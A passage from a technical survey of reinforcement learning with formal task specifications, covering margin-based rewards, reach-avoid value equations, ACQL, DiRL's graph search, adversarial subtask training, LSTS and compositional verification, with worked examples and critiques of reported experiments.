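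The paper also gives a lower bound on the gap between policies that differ at all:

(2D)^(−2·|A|·|S|) · 2^(−2·|S|)

Here |S| is the number of states, |A| the number of actions, and D a common denominator of the transition probabilities. For a small MDP with ten states, four actions and coin-flip probabilities (D = 2), this comes to 2⁻¹⁸⁰, so the proof guarantees optimal policies only from stage 180 onward.

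In practice the algorithm was much faster. It was run ten times on each of nine standard verification benchmarks, with up to 36 hours per run on a single processor core. The policies' success rates settled at stage 2 in the median and at stage 2.3 on average. On the Dining Philosophers benchmark, the policy was optimal from stage 2, but the bounds only began to converge around stage 16, so a user who didn't know the right answer would have to wait for the bounds to converge.

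Settling at stage 2 also suggests that some of the benchmarks are easy. In Zeroconf, for example, the best possible probability of reaching the goal is 0, so every policy is optimal and would pass the test. The implementation includes changes to the published algorithm that are meant to speed it up, but on Dining Philosophers, convergence was similar when the theoretical number of simulations was used.

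The method counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state, which works only when there are few enough states to revisit. A robot with a continuous position almost never returns to exactly the same state. Such robots need neural networks that generalise across states, and these networks learn slowly when the reward is nearly always 0.

### Margins

A margin gives the learner more to work with by measuring how far a run is from success or failure. Let r(s) be positive inside the exit region and negative outside it, for instance 1 minus the distance to the region's centre. Let q(s) be positive in allowed states and negative in forbidden ones. A run's margin for the reach-avoid sub-task is then

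max over t of min{ r(sₜ), q(s₀), …, q(sₜ) }

A robot that passes an obstacle with 0.3 to spare and stops 0.2 from the centre of the exit region has a margin of min{0.8, 0.3} = 0.3. A run that gets no closer than 3 to the centre has a margin of −2, and one that gets as close as 2.5 has a margin of −1.5. These last two runs both fail, but the second has a higher margin, whereas a sparse reward gives 0 to both.

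Standard reinforcement learning adds up rewards, so it can't maximise a quantity made of maxima and minima. A branch of control theory called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability has equations that can. Sharpless, So and colleagues, in *Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control*, build on the reach-avoid Bellman equation. If V(s) is the best margin the agent can achieve from state s, and V⁺(s) is the highest V among the states it can move to next, then

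V(s) = min{ max{ r(s), V⁺(s) }, q(s) }

The inner maximum takes the better of stopping now and continuing. The outer minimum caps the result at the safety margin of the current state. If V(s) is positive, the agent can complete the sub-task from s.

This equation can have several solutions, for the same reason as the undiscounted equations above. The learner therefore uses a discounted version:

V(s) = (1 − γ)·min{ r(s), q(s) } + γ·min{ max{ r(s), V⁺(s) }, q(s) }

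For every γ below 1 it has exactly one solution, which approaches the true best margin as γ approaches 1. The following table shows how this works in an invented corridor of four cells, with the exit at cell 4 and a narrow spot at cell 3:

| Cell | r | q | V, no discounting | V, γ = 0.9 | V, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 3 | 0.5 | −0.20 | 0.43 |
| 2 | −2 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
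| 3 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without discounting, the value stays at 0.5 however long the corridor is, because it depends only on the tightest spot. With γ = 0.9, the value at cell 1 is negative, which wrongly implies that the agent cannot reach the exit from there. Margins therefore don't remove the distortion from discounting, but a learner can reduce it by raising γ towards 1 during training.

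### Exits that lead somewhere

An exit region may contain a trap, and AutoSpec can repair this only after a policy has failed there. Margins make it possible to solve the problem by including the value of the next sub-task in the current target.

Suppose a robot must reach N targets in any order and always avoid the forbidden states. Let V₋ᵢ(s) be the best margin for the task that remains once the robot has reached target i. Sharpless and colleagues prove that the best margin for the whole task equals the best margin for a single reach-avoid sub-task with the exit function

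r̃(s) = maxᵢ min{ rᵢ(s), V₋ᵢ(s) }

The robot should reach any of the targets at a point from which it can still complete the rest. If part of a target region is a trap, V₋ᵢ is negative there, so that part doesn't count as an exit.

Calculating the best margin for each requirement separately and taking the minimum is not enough, because different runs may achieve those margins. Suppose the only way to a room leads through an obstacle. A robot can reach the room by going through the obstacle, or avoid the obstacle by standing still. Both requirements have positive values, so the minimum is positive, but no single run meets both.

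Applying the theorem repeatedly gives a graph of values, one for each set of remaining targets. The number of sets doubles with every target, so ten targets that can be reached in any order require 1,024 values. If the order is fixed, the graph is a chain, and its size grows only in proportion to the number of targets. For tasks that repeat forever, the paper adds an equation in which the values form a loop.

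The learning algorithm, VDPPO, is a variant of PPO, a widely used method that improves a policy in small steps. It trains one network for all the values and another for all the policies, with an extra input that identifies the sub-task. It trains on all sub-tasks at the same time, using for each one the current estimates for those that follow it. In a simple simulation, VDPPO learned to visit up to 128 targets in a fixed order, more than any of the four methods it was compared with. Policies trained with VDPPO also controlled a drone and a four-legged robot that together herded three other drones through a gap.

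The theorems hold only if actions have predictable results. Suppose a policy has two equally likely outcomes: an exit margin of 1 with a safety margin of −1, or the reverse. Each margin averages 0, but the overall margin, which is the smaller of the two, is −1 in every run. The average of the minima can therefore be lower than the minimum of the averages, so the paper's equalities become inequalities in a random environment. According to the paper, the learning algorithm can still be used there, but without the exactness.

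It is also unclear how much the margins contributed to these results. Sharpless and colleagues warn that a robot may reach its target and then move far away just to increase its safety margin. In most of their experiments, they used yes-or-no functions for r and q, with steeper graded functions for targets the agent rarely reached. The good results therefore mainly support splitting the task and linking the values.

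### Keeping progress and safety apart

An agent can also learn about progress and safety separately. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) presents ACQL, a method that translates the specification into an automaton. For each automaton state, ACQL extracts the subgoals that lead onwards and a safety condition that rules out any transition from which the task can no longer succeed. The safety condition can change during the task, for example when an area is forbidden only until the robot has picked something up.

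The agent learns two functions of its state s and action a. Qʳ(s, a) estimates the discounted reward, which is 1 for every step in an accepting automaton state. Qᶜ(s, a) estimates the smallest safety margin c over the rest of the run, using the training target

γ_c · min{ c(s, a), Qᶜ(s′, a′) } + (1 − γ_c) · c(s, a)

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ_c rises towards 1 during training. The agent then picks the action with the highest Qʳ among those with Qᶜ above 0. A large reward can't compensate for a dangerous action, as it could if both were part of a single sum.

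The reward is still sparse, so ACQL uses hindsight experience replay. If the agent was meant to reach point A but ended at point B, the algorithm also stores the run as a successful attempt to reach B. Because the subgoal is an input to the network, what the agent learns about reaching B can help it reach A.

The researchers compared ACQL with a reward-machine method and with the Logical Options Framework (LOF), which trains a separate policy for every subgoal and subtracts 1,000 from the reward for each unsafe step. They used three simulated robots: a point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged "ant". The table gives the average success rates for the robots in that order, over five training runs per robot.

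| Task | ACQL | LOF |
|---|---|---|
| Two goals in order | 83.8 / 100 / 98.8% | 98.8 / 98.8 / 91.2% |
| Two goals in any order | 98.8 / 92.5 / 98.8% | 100 / 92.5 / 76.2% |
| One goal and an obstacle | 100 / 95.0 / 85.0% | 0 / 15.0 / 8.8% |
| Obstacle that disappears after the first goal | 60.0 / 97.5 / 87.5% | 0 / 0 / 0% |
| Endless loop with an obstacle | 62.5 / 82.5 / 77.5% | 0 / 0 / 0% |

LOF's separate policies do about as well as ACQL without obstacles but nearly always fail with them, even though the penalty for unsafe steps is huge. The reward-machine method's success rate stayed below 4% in all but one of the fifteen cases. ACQL's average success rate of 60% for the point mass has a standard deviation of 54.8 points. Three perfect training runs and two complete failures would produce the same figures, so the average doesn't mean that a typical policy works 60% of the time.

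Removing either of the method's two main components greatly reduced the success rate. Without hindsight replay, the average fell from 91.5% to 12.9% (excluding the endless task). Replacing the smallest safety margin with a conventional sum of costs reduced success on the tasks with obstacles from 75.4% to 4.6%. The researchers also trained a policy for a robot arm in a storage cabinet. It succeeded in all 16 simulated runs, and they then used it on the real arm but give no success rate.

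For finite MDPs, the paper proves that ACQL converges to an optimal solution. Optimal here means maximizing discounted reward, so ACQL can still prefer a short route that might fail the task to a longer, more reliable one, as long as the short route doesn't risk a safety violation. In a random environment, the safety rule constrains only the average safety margin, so a policy can satisfy it while violating safety in some runs. For example, a policy with a margin of 1 in 60% of runs and −1 in the other 40% has an average margin of 0.2 and passes.

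### When a larger margin means fewer successes

Averages cause the same trouble when the margin is the reward itself. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026), in *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, write tasks as trees. The leaves are simple formulas with margins, such as "reach A", and the inner nodes combine them in sequence, in parallel or as alternatives. If Φₜ is the margin of the run up to step t, the main part of the reward is

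rₜ = α(γₛΦₜ − Φₜ₋₁)

where α is a scale and γₛ a discount factor. When the agent adds up these rewards, the intermediate terms cancel, and only the first and last margins remain. It therefore gains nothing by moving back and forth to collect the same progress twice.

The reward needs extra terms in two situations. After a safety violation, the run's margin can never recover, so the reward for further steps would be 0 however the agent behaved. The method therefore adds a penalty for every step in a forbidden state. When several requirements apply in parallel, the margin depends on only one of them at a time, so another term rewards progress on the rest.

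Let U be the final discounted margin of a run, multiplied by α, minus the safety penalties. U is never positive for a run that violates the specification. If U* is the largest value that any run can have, then every policy satisfies

satisfaction probability ≥ E[U] / U*

The bound holds because only successful runs can add a positive amount to the average, and none adds more than U*. It gives a useful minimum for the success rate, but it is a poor way to choose between policies. Suppose U* is 1. One policy always succeeds with U = 0.2, and another succeeds with U = 1 in 70% of runs and narrowly fails in the rest, with U close to 0. Their averages are 0.2 and about 0.7, so training favours the second policy even though it fails in 30% of runs. For the first policy, which always succeeds, the bound guarantees a success rate of only 20%.

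Krsmanović and Finkbeiner acknowledge this problem for random environments. For deterministic environments with finitely many actions and a fixed time limit, they prove that a policy with the highest expected return always satisfies the specification, provided that some run with positive U exists from almost every starting state. In random environments, a designer could limit the reward for succeeding by a wide margin. If U can't exceed 0.2 in the example, the reliable policy averages 0.2 and the other about 0.14, so the reliable one is preferred. But the lower this limit, the closer the reward comes to the sparse one it was meant to replace.

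Their experiments suggest that margins help a lot with some sub-tasks and not at all with others. In a small grid, rewards based on margins led to a 100% success rate on a task with two goals in order, compared with 2% for a sparse reward. On a continuous task with a goal and hazards, both rewards had a 0% success rate. The full method reached 64% on that task because it also uses the tree as a curriculum, in which the agent first learns to reach the goal and the hazards only start to matter later.

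Each figure is an average over 20 training runs, but the environments are small. The comparison with SpectRL is also less informative than it appears, because the researchers ran SpectRL with a sparse reward, and its results were almost identical to the sparse method's. Jothimurugan's dissertation tests SpectRL both with and without shaped rewards, so a shaped version would have been a stronger baseline.

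### Learning to predict success

An agent can learn the probability of success instead of a margin. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (Brozovich, Zhang and Ying, 2026) trains two networks in alternation. The predictor takes the run so far and estimates the probability that the agent will satisfy the specification at a later step if it continues with its current policy. The actor chooses actions based on the current state and the predictor's internal features, the numbers from which the predictor calculates its estimate.

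Training the predictor requires only a yes-or-no label for each partial run, indicating whether the specification was later satisfied. The runs have a fixed length, so the actor can learn without discounting. The method also doesn't need an automaton. The paper argues that the features can replace the automaton as a memory of what the agent has already done, because different stages of a task usually have different chances of success.

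They prove this under a strong assumption. The predictor's error must be at most ε, and in every environment state, the success probabilities of any two automaton states must differ by more than 4ε. Then, in a given environment state, predictions for the same automaton state differ by at most 2ε, and predictions for different automaton states differ by more than 2ε. The predictions therefore identify the automaton state, so some policy that uses only the current environment state and the features is optimal. The proof doesn't show that training will find this policy.

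The assumption fails in ordinary cases. Suppose a robot has to visit two rooms, has visited one, and now stands halfway between them. Its chance of success may be the same whichever room it has visited, but the direction it has to go depends on which room is left. Early in training the assumption fails everywhere, because a policy that never succeeds has a success probability of 0 at every stage.

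The features may still contain the missing information, even if the predicted probability doesn't. Brozovich and colleagues tested this by training a linear classifier to read the automaton state from the predictor's internal state. The classifier was right more than 99% of the time on two tasks with a simulated four-legged robot, and 94% of the time on a counting task in a grid.

On one of the robot tasks, Actor-Predictor earned an average reward of 0.091, compared with 0.072 and 0.057 for two methods that were given the automaton, but it learned more slowly than either. In a counting task, the agent had to do one errand n times and then another n times, with a higher reward for a larger n. No finite automaton can represent this task for every n, and even with n capped at 15 the automaton had 137 states. Actor-Predictor reached n = 9 in four of five training runs and got stuck at n = 1 in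 the fifth. The best competing method reached n = 2.

Much of that lead seems to depend on how the method weights rewards. It replaces a run's reward R with exp(βR), where β = 10, so a run that reaches n = 2 counts about 22,000 times as much as one that reaches n = 1. When the researchers lowered β to 1, Actor-Predictor got stuck at n = 1, just as GRPO did. GRPO is the standard algorithm on which Actor-Predictor's actor is based, and it ran without such weights, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the predictor from that of the weights.

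For a single yes-or-no sub-task, the weights would have no effect, because the algorithm rescales the rewards in each batch to a common average and spread. After rescaling, a batch with only two different rewards is the same for any β. With graded rewards, the weights favor risky policies. A policy that reaches n = 2 in one run out of 100 and otherwise achieves nothing would score higher than one that reaches n = 1 every time.

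## Searching the graph while training the policies

Only training can reveal that a wall blocks one of the four edges in the nine-room graph. Jothimurugan and colleagues developed an algorithm, DiRL, that searches the graph and trains the policies at the same time. They see two problems with the more obvious procedure, which is to train a policy for every edge, measure how often each one succeeds, and then search for the most reliable path. It spends training time on edges that no good plan uses. Each policy also needs states to start practising from, and those depend on the policies that brought the robot to that edge.

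### Success rates as distances

DiRL is built around Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for finding the shortest path in a graph. Dijkstra's algorithm adds up the lengths of edges, whereas the success probabilities of successive sub-tasks multiply. Logarithms turn one into the other, so DiRL gives each edge e the cost

c(e) = −log P(e)

where P(e) is the probability that the policy for e safely reaches its target region. A success rate of 0.95 costs 0.051, a rate of 0.9 costs 0.105, and a rate of 0.5 costs 0.693. A policy that never succeeds has an infinite cost. Two edges with a rate of 0.9 cost 0.211 together, and exp(−0.211) gives back their product, 0.81. The cheapest path is therefore the one with the highest product. Dijkstra's algorithm also requires that no edge has a negative length, which holds here because no probability exceeds 1.

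### The algorithm step by step

DiRL keeps a list of the paths it has found so far, starting with the empty path at the initial vertex. It then repeats four steps:

1. **Choose a vertex.** Among the vertices it hasn't processed yet, DiRL takes the one with the cheapest known path from the start. If this is a final vertex, DiRL stops and returns the policies along that path.
2. **Collect entry states.** It runs the policies along the path from the beginning, and records the state in which each successful run first enters the vertex's region.
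3. **Train.** For every edge that leaves the vertex, it trains a policy that starts from the recorded states.
4. **Measure.** It estimates each new policy's success rate from sample runs, converts the rate into a cost, and adds the extended path to the list.

The states recorded in step 2 form the entry distribution of the next policies, which is the distribution of states in which they will start. Because DiRL trains along the same path that it later returns, each policy on the final path starts from the same distribution in training as in use.

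With invented success rates, the search for the nine-room task could go like this:

| Vertex processed | Policies trained | Success rate | Cost of the path so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | to top-left / to bottom-right | 0.90 / 0.98 | 0.105 / 0.020 |
| Bottom-right | to top-right | 0 | infinite |
| Top-left | to top-right | 0.95 | 0.157 |
| Top-right | none (final vertex) | | |

DiRL explores the bottom-right room first because it is easier to reach. The only edge out of that room fails, so DiRL explores the top-left room next and finds a path with a success rate of exp(−0.157), or about 0.855.

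DiRL had to train all four policies here, but it can often skip some. Suppose a door connected the bottom-right and top-right rooms, the edge between them had a success rate of 0.9, and only half of all runs reached the top-left room. The top-right room would then be at a distance of 0.126 and the top-left room at 0.693, so DiRL would finish without training the edge from the top-left room.

In principle, DiRL trains each edge with a sparse reward. In their experiments, Jothimurugan and colleagues used margins instead. If b(s) is the margin for being in the target region and c(s) the margin for being in an allowed state, the reward for moving to state s′ is

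b(s′) + min{0, c(s′)}

so the safety term punishes violations but pays nothing for extra distance from danger. Some edges have two constraints in a row, such as first quiet and then slow. While the robot has been quiet throughout, the safety term uses the larger of the two margins, and after the first noise it uses only the margin for "slow". The sum of these rewards is not the probability of success, but DiRL measures that separately in step 4. A badly chosen reward can therefore produce a bad policy, but it doesn't give that policy a misleadingly low cost.

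Step 3 relies on a simulator that can restart from any observed state. Without one, running the earlier policies before each practice run would produce the same entry distribution but require more interaction with the environment. If those policies reach a region half the time, each practice run there needs two attempts to reach it on average.

### Why the path cost gives a guarantee

Let ρ be a path from the initial vertex to a final one, with edges e₀, …, eₖ₋₁. Let πⱼ be the policy for edge eⱼ and ηⱼ its entry distribution. The cost of the path is

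c(ρ) = −Σⱼ log P(eⱼ; πⱼ, ηⱼ)

Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that the policy that follows ρ satisfies the specification with probability at least exp(−c(ρ)). The proof has four steps:

1. Any run that follows ρ satisfies the specification. Some runs may satisfy it in another way, so the satisfaction probability is at least the probability of following ρ.
2. Of the runs that follow ρ, the proof counts only those that complete every edge at the first opportunity, which is also when the robot switches to the next policy. Leaving out the others can only lower the probability.
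3. A run of this kind completes e₀ and then completes the rest of the path from wherever it has arrived. Its probability is P(e₀; π₀, η₀) times the probability of completing the rest, given that e₀ succeeded. Under that condition, the robot's state has distribution η₁ by definition. What happens next in an MDP depends only on the current state, so the second factor is simply the success rate of the remaining path from η₁.
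4. Repeating step 3 for each edge gives the product P(e₀; π₀, η₀) · … · P(eₖ₋₁; πₖ₋₁, ηₖ₋₁), which equals exp(−c(ρ)).

The proof doesn't assume that the sub-tasks succeed or fail independently, because each factor is conditioned on the success of the earlier edges. The entry distribution therefore matters for measuring a policy's success as well as for training it. If DiRL tested a policy from random points in a room but the robot always arrived in one corner, the product could be too high or too low.

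The bound also holds no matter how the policies were trained, as long as the probabilities are correct. DiRL only has estimates of them, and small errors compound over a long path. If ten policies each have an estimated success rate of 95% but a true rate of 93%, the estimate for the whole path is 60%, while the true value is 48%.

### How the search can miss the best plan

Dijkstra's algorithm keeps only the shortest path to each vertex. This is safe when edge lengths are fixed, because the remaining distance is the same whichever path led to the vertex. In DiRL the lengths aren't fixed, because the success rate of an edge depends on how the robot entered the region where the edge begins. Jothimurugan and colleagues acknowledge this and call their search order "an effective heuristic".

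A constructed example shows what can go wrong. A robot has to go through a west door or an east door, then reach a hall, and then an exit:

(achieve west or achieve east); achieve hall; achieve exit

A trench runs through the hall, and the exit is on the east side. The west door is easier to get through, but a robot that uses it arrives on the wrong side of the trench.

| Route | Start to hall | Hall to exit | Whole task | Cost to hall | Total cost |
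|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (west door) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.475 | 0.051 | 0.744 |
| B (east door) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.105 | 0.211 |

When DiRL processes the hall, route A is the most reliable way there. DiRL collects entry states from route A, trains the policy for the last edge from those states, and gets a success rate of 0.50. It never trains or tests that edge from the east side, so it returns route A with a success rate of 0.475. The bound is correct for route A but does not cover the better plan the search missed. If no robot could cross the trench, DiRL would find no working plan, although one with a success rate of 0.81 exists.

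The designer can avoid the problem here by writing the formula differently:

(achieve west; achieve hall; achieve exit) or (achieve east; achieve hall; achieve exit)

The same runs satisfy both formulas, but the second gives the hall and the exit a separate vertex for each route. DiRL then trains the last edge from both sides and finds route B. So two formulas with the same meaning can lead to different policies. But separating all routes quickly becomes impractical. The earlier task, with ten successive choices among three rooms, has 59,049 routes.

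Even a single path can perform worse than necessary, because the policy that enters the hall gets no extra reward for arriving on the better side of the trench.

DiRL also follows the same path from every state in a region. Suppose a robot enters a hall on the left half of the time and on the right otherwise, and two routes lead from the hall to the goal. The first route works 95% of the time from the left and 15% from the right, while the second works 15% of the time from the left and 95% from the right. Always taking the same route succeeds 55% of the time, while a planner that chose the route based on the robot's position could succeed 95% of the time. Jothimurugan and colleagues expect that a modified algorithm could remove this limitation.

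### Results for rooms and a robot arm

The main test of DiRL used a building with sixteen rooms in a four-by-four grid. It had five specifications, made up of segments, and all of them required the robot to avoid obstacles. In each segment, the robot must reach the room diagonally opposite its current one in some rectangle of rooms, passing through at least one of the rectangle's other two corners. The first specification is half a segment, where the robot only has to reach one of those two corners. The other four contain one, two, three and four full segments. The abstract graphs for the five specifications have 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16 edges, according to the rules for building them.

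The edge policies were small neural networks with two hidden layers of 30 neurons. DiRL trained them with ARS, a method that makes random changes to a policy and moves it towards the changes that work best. The number of practice runs per edge was fixed in advance, between 6,000 and 72,000. DiRL returns a policy only when its search ends, so each point on its learning curve required a separate run of the whole algorithm.

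Averaged over ten runs, DiRL learned good policies for all five specifications, both with every door open and with many doors blocked. With the doors open, none of the other methods got beyond the second specification, the one with a single full segment. Jothimurugan and colleagues explain these failures differently for each method:

- The method based on TLTL, a variant of LTL, learns policies without memory, which can't handle most of these tasks.
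- The original SpectRL learning method has memory, but it neither splits the learning problem nor plans.
- QRM and HRM, the two reward-machine methods, have no planner.
- R-AVI, an earlier method by three of the same researchers, does plan over the abstract graph, but it retrains every edge several times for different starting distributions. DiRL trains each edge at most once.

The comparison was careful in some respects. The other methods had longer runs, in proportion to the longest path in the graph, so that they had time to finish the task. For R-AVI, every run that reached the final region counted as a success, which can only overstate its performance. But DiRL used restarts to begin training partway through the task, which gave it an advantage over methods that learn from the initial state.

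The number of steps DiRL needed to reach a given success rate grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges. This is partly by design, because DiRL gives each edge it trains the same number of practice runs. But longer paths also require better policies. To succeed 90% of the time, a path of two edges needs a success rate of about 0.95 per edge, while the eight-edge path for the longest specification needs about 0.987. Growth could have been much faster than linear if the last few percentage points had taken many more steps to learn, but apparently they didn't in these rooms, where a sub-task means walking from one room to another.

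The second test used Fetch, a simulated robot arm with 25 numbers in its state and four in each action. In two of the tasks, the arm had to pick up a block and bring it to a random or a fixed location. In the third, it had to lift the block and then take it to two locations in order, with a choice between two such pairs. DiRL used TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. Each edge got at most 4,000 practice runs of 40 steps, or at most 1.12 million steps in total for the third task's seven edges. Over five runs, DiRL learned all three tasks, although the third took longer, and the other methods were ineffective.

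The arm results support splitting the task more than searching the graph. The graphs of the first two tasks have only one path, so Dijkstra's algorithm has no alternatives to compare. The predicates also improved the entry distribution. "Near the block" is true only if the gripper is slightly above the block, aligned with it, and open to about twice its width, so a robot that completes this sub-task is already in a good position to grasp. With a looser predicate, such as "within 10 centimetres of the block", the second policy would have had to start from much more awkward positions.

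### Preparing for the worst next sub-task

Choosing predicates this carefully is difficult for a racing car. *Robust Subtask Learning for Compositional Generalization* (Jothimurugan, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) considers a small autonomous car that must drive any track made of five kinds of segment: straight, left, right, sharp left and sharp right. The car senses its surroundings with 1,081 laser distance readings and controls its throttle and steering. If each policy learns only to reach the end of its own segment, the car may arrive close to a wall and facing it, leaving the next policy little chance of completing its segment.

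Their solution is to treat training as a game against an adversary. Whenever the car completes a segment, the adversary chooses the next one, and it always tries to make the car do badly. Let V(s, σ) be the value of being in state s with sub-task σ still to complete. At the end of a segment, the car's state is worth

min over σ′ of V(s, σ′)

which is its value for the worst possible next sub-task. The current policy receives this number, discounted, on top of its own reward.

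Suppose a car can leave a bend in two ways. If it leaves fast and close to the inside wall, the next policy succeeds with probability 0.95 on a straight but only 0.50 on a sharp right. If it leaves more slowly and in the middle of the track, the next policy succeeds with probability 0.85 on both. The worst cases are 0.50 and 0.85, so the policy learns to take the slower exit in the middle. Sharpless and colleagues' exit function also accounts for the remaining task, but it uses the best option instead of the worst, because in their setting the robot decides what to do next.

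Adversarial training can make a policy needlessly cautious. If every track consisted only of straights, the cautious exit would lower the success rate from 0.95 to 0.85. The designer can reduce this loss by allowing the adversary to choose only segments that could actually come next.

For finite MDPs, the paper proves that a version of Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action in each state, converges with probability 1 to the best policies for this game. The value of the game is also a lower bound on the value for any fixed sequence of sub-tasks, because the adversary can react to the car's state, while a track is set in advance. Both results are about discounted rewards, not the probability of satisfying the specification. The reward for each segment includes a bonus for completing it, and if the bonus is large enough, runs that complete more segments score higher.

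The paper presents two practical algorithms, ROSAC and AROSAC. ROSAC plays the game directly. It needs no separate network for the adversary because it can identify the worst next sub-task from the learned values. It picks that sub-task most of the time and a random one otherwise. AROSAC trains all policies in parallel, using the values from the previous round, and adds every policy's exit states to a shared pool of starting states.

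They tested both on the car, with tracks of up to 25 segments, and on a simpler robot that had to leave a series of up to five identical rooms by the left, right or upper exit. They used five training runs for the car and averaged the robot's results over ten. During testing, one opponent chose sub-tasks at random and another used a search algorithm to find sequences on which the policies would fail. ROSAC and AROSAC did better than all four other methods in both environments and against both opponents, with ROSAC ahead of AROSAC.

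Dagger is the most informative of the four. Like DiRL, it collects starting states from the exits that the policies reach, but it does not account for the subtasks that follow. It could not complete long sequences. In the rooms, its policies sometimes went through the left half of an exit, which made the right exit of the next room hard to reach. Training each policy on the states where it will really start is therefore not enough if earlier policies keep ending in bad ones.

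In another test in the rooms, the researchers let ROSAC practise on random sequences while still valuing each exit by its worst next sub-task. The resulting policies were also good but took more samples to learn. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from how the method values exits, and less from practising on difficult sequences. But with only three exits, random sequences contain the difficult combinations often enough. An adversary that selects difficult combinations might matter more with hundreds of possible sub-tasks.

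Another response is to leave the exits as they are and prepare each skill for a wider range of starting states. *Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation* (2026) reports evidence for this from a real robot on 13 tasks of two to five steps. The robot consistently got further when it ran one skill at a time than when it used a model fine-tuned on instructions for whole tasks. The paper attributes good performance on new combinations both to this step-by-step execution and to skills that can start from a broader range of states. It measures average progress through a list of milestones, so a robot that completes four of five steps gets most of the credit, whereas the same run would fail a specification that requires all five.

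### Spending less practice on unpromising edges

DiRL's fixed number of practice runs per edge causes a different kind of waste. If the number is too low, training fails on difficult edges, and if it is too high, DiRL wastes samples on easy and hopeless ones. *Logical Specifications-guided Dynamic Task Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shukla, Wright and colleagues, 2024) instead uses LSTS, which shifts practice between edges according to how well training on each is going.

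LSTS has a "teacher", which chooses edges, and a "student", which practises them. The teacher keeps a score Q[e] for each edge that the student can currently work on. It usually picks the edge with the highest score and sometimes a random one. The student practises that edge for a short time, and the teacher updates the score with the student's average return g:

Q[e] ← αg + (1 − α)Q[e]

where α determines how quickly old results fade. An edge counts as learned when its success rate reaches a threshold η and its returns have stopped improving. The teacher then adds the edges that lead on from there, and discards every edge that could only have led to the vertex the student can now reach.

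In the paper's main example, an agent in a grid must pick up one of two keys, open a door and reach a goal, without touching lava. The first key is much farther from the door than the second. The student starts by practicing fetching each key. Once it can fetch the second key and open the door with it, the teacher drops the edge from the first key to the door, and the student spends all remaining practice on reaching the goal. LSTS doesn't need restarts either, because the student reaches each new starting region by running the policies it has already learned.

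The following results for this task are averages over ten trials. DiRLᶜ is Shukla and colleagues' modified version of DiRL, which stops training an edge once the edge counts as learned. LSTSᶜᵗ is a version of LSTS that continues to the next sub-task after a success instead of returning to the start.

| Method | Steps (millions) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| LSTSᶜᵗ | 2.45 | 0.95 |
| LSTS | 2.72 | 0.96 |
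| DiRLᶜ | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| DiRL | 5.47 | 0.94 |
| QRM | 50 | 0.05 |

Three further methods, including learning the whole task from scratch, had a success rate of 0 after 50 million steps. The paper claims savings of "orders of magnitude" over a group of methods that includes DiRL, but the saving over DiRL itself is a factor of two. About half of that saving (1.41 of 2.75 million steps) comes from stopping when an edge is learned, as DiRLᶜ does, and the rest comes from the teacher.

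LSTS also needed fewer steps than DiRLᶜ on two simulated robots, about two million fewer for a wheeled robot with a camera and about half a million fewer for an arm that pushes two objects. In a search-and-rescue task, where the agent had to open a door, put out a fire and rescue survivors, the graph had 24 paths. LSTS reached a success rate of 0.87 after 8.61 million steps, while none of the other methods tested got above 0.05 in 50 million. This comparison did not include DiRL, so it doesn't show how much the teacher helps on larger graphs.

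The savings come from giving up alternatives early, which makes the problem with the trench worse. With a threshold of 0.9, LSTS would discard the east door as soon as the student could reliably reach the hall through the west one. The success rate on the last edge would then level off at 0.5, below the threshold, with no other edge left to try. DiRL would at least return a plan that works 47.5% of the time. Shukla and colleagues suggest practising the alternatives less often instead of discarding them, so the student could still eventually find the better route, but they leave this for future work.

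## Dividing a required success rate among sub-tasks

With DiRL, the designer learns how reliable a plan is only after training. LSTS trains each edge up to a threshold that the designer has to pick. Often the requirement concerns the whole task, for example that a robot must finish it with a probability of at least 0.95. *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) starts from that probability and calculates a minimum success rate for every sub-task. The method trains the policies that fall short and changes the plan if one of them can't reach its minimum. An extended version from 2023 adds a full account of the theory and further experiments.

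### Subsystems and their interfaces

A subsystem c consists of its entry states, exit states, time limit and policy:

c = (I_c, F_c, T_c, π_c)

The designer fixes the first three before training, so only the policy is left to learn.

Each subsystem also has a minimum success rate p_c. Its policy must reach an exit state within the time limit with probability at least p_c from every entry state, not just on average across them.

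A collection of subsystems is composable if, for every pair i and j,

F_i ⊆ I_j or F_i ∩ I_j = ∅

Each exit region must lie either entirely inside or entirely outside any given entry region. *A Multifidelity Sim-to-Real Pipeline for Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Neary, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) meets this condition for a wheeled robot by making the exit regions smaller than the entry regions. Each subsystem takes the robot from one location and heading to another. The robot can start anywhere within 3 metres of the first location and 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) of the first heading, and must finish within 1 metre and 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of the second. The end point of one subsystem is the starting point of the next, so each exit region fits inside the entry region that follows. If the exit regions were larger than the entry regions, the robot could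 complete a sub-task in a position from which the next policy had never been trained.

### The high-level model

The planner only needs to track which subsystems can start from the robot's current state, so it treats two environment states as the same if exactly the same subsystems can start from both. The target region becomes the goal state of the high-level model. All states outside the target from which no subsystem can start become a single failure state.

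Composability ensures that all exit states of a subsystem fall into the same group, so every subsystem has exactly one successor. If g is a group in which c can start, the transition probabilities are

P(g, c, g′) = p_c if g′ is the successor of c, 1 − p_c if g′ is the failure state, and 0 otherwise

The result is a small MDP with one unknown number per action. For the labyrinth with lava, it has twelve actions, one for each subsystem. The model records only where subsystems start and end. A robot halfway across a room is in a state where no subsystem can start, but it hasn't failed as long as its current subsystem is running.

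The states of the high-level model stand for places, rather than for progress through one particular task as in a reward machine, so the subsystems can be reused in other tasks.

### Why the prediction is a lower bound

Suppose every subsystem meets its minimum p_c from every entry state. Neary and colleagues prove that, for any plan μ,

Pr(the robot reaches the target under μ) ≥ Pr(the model reaches its goal under μ)

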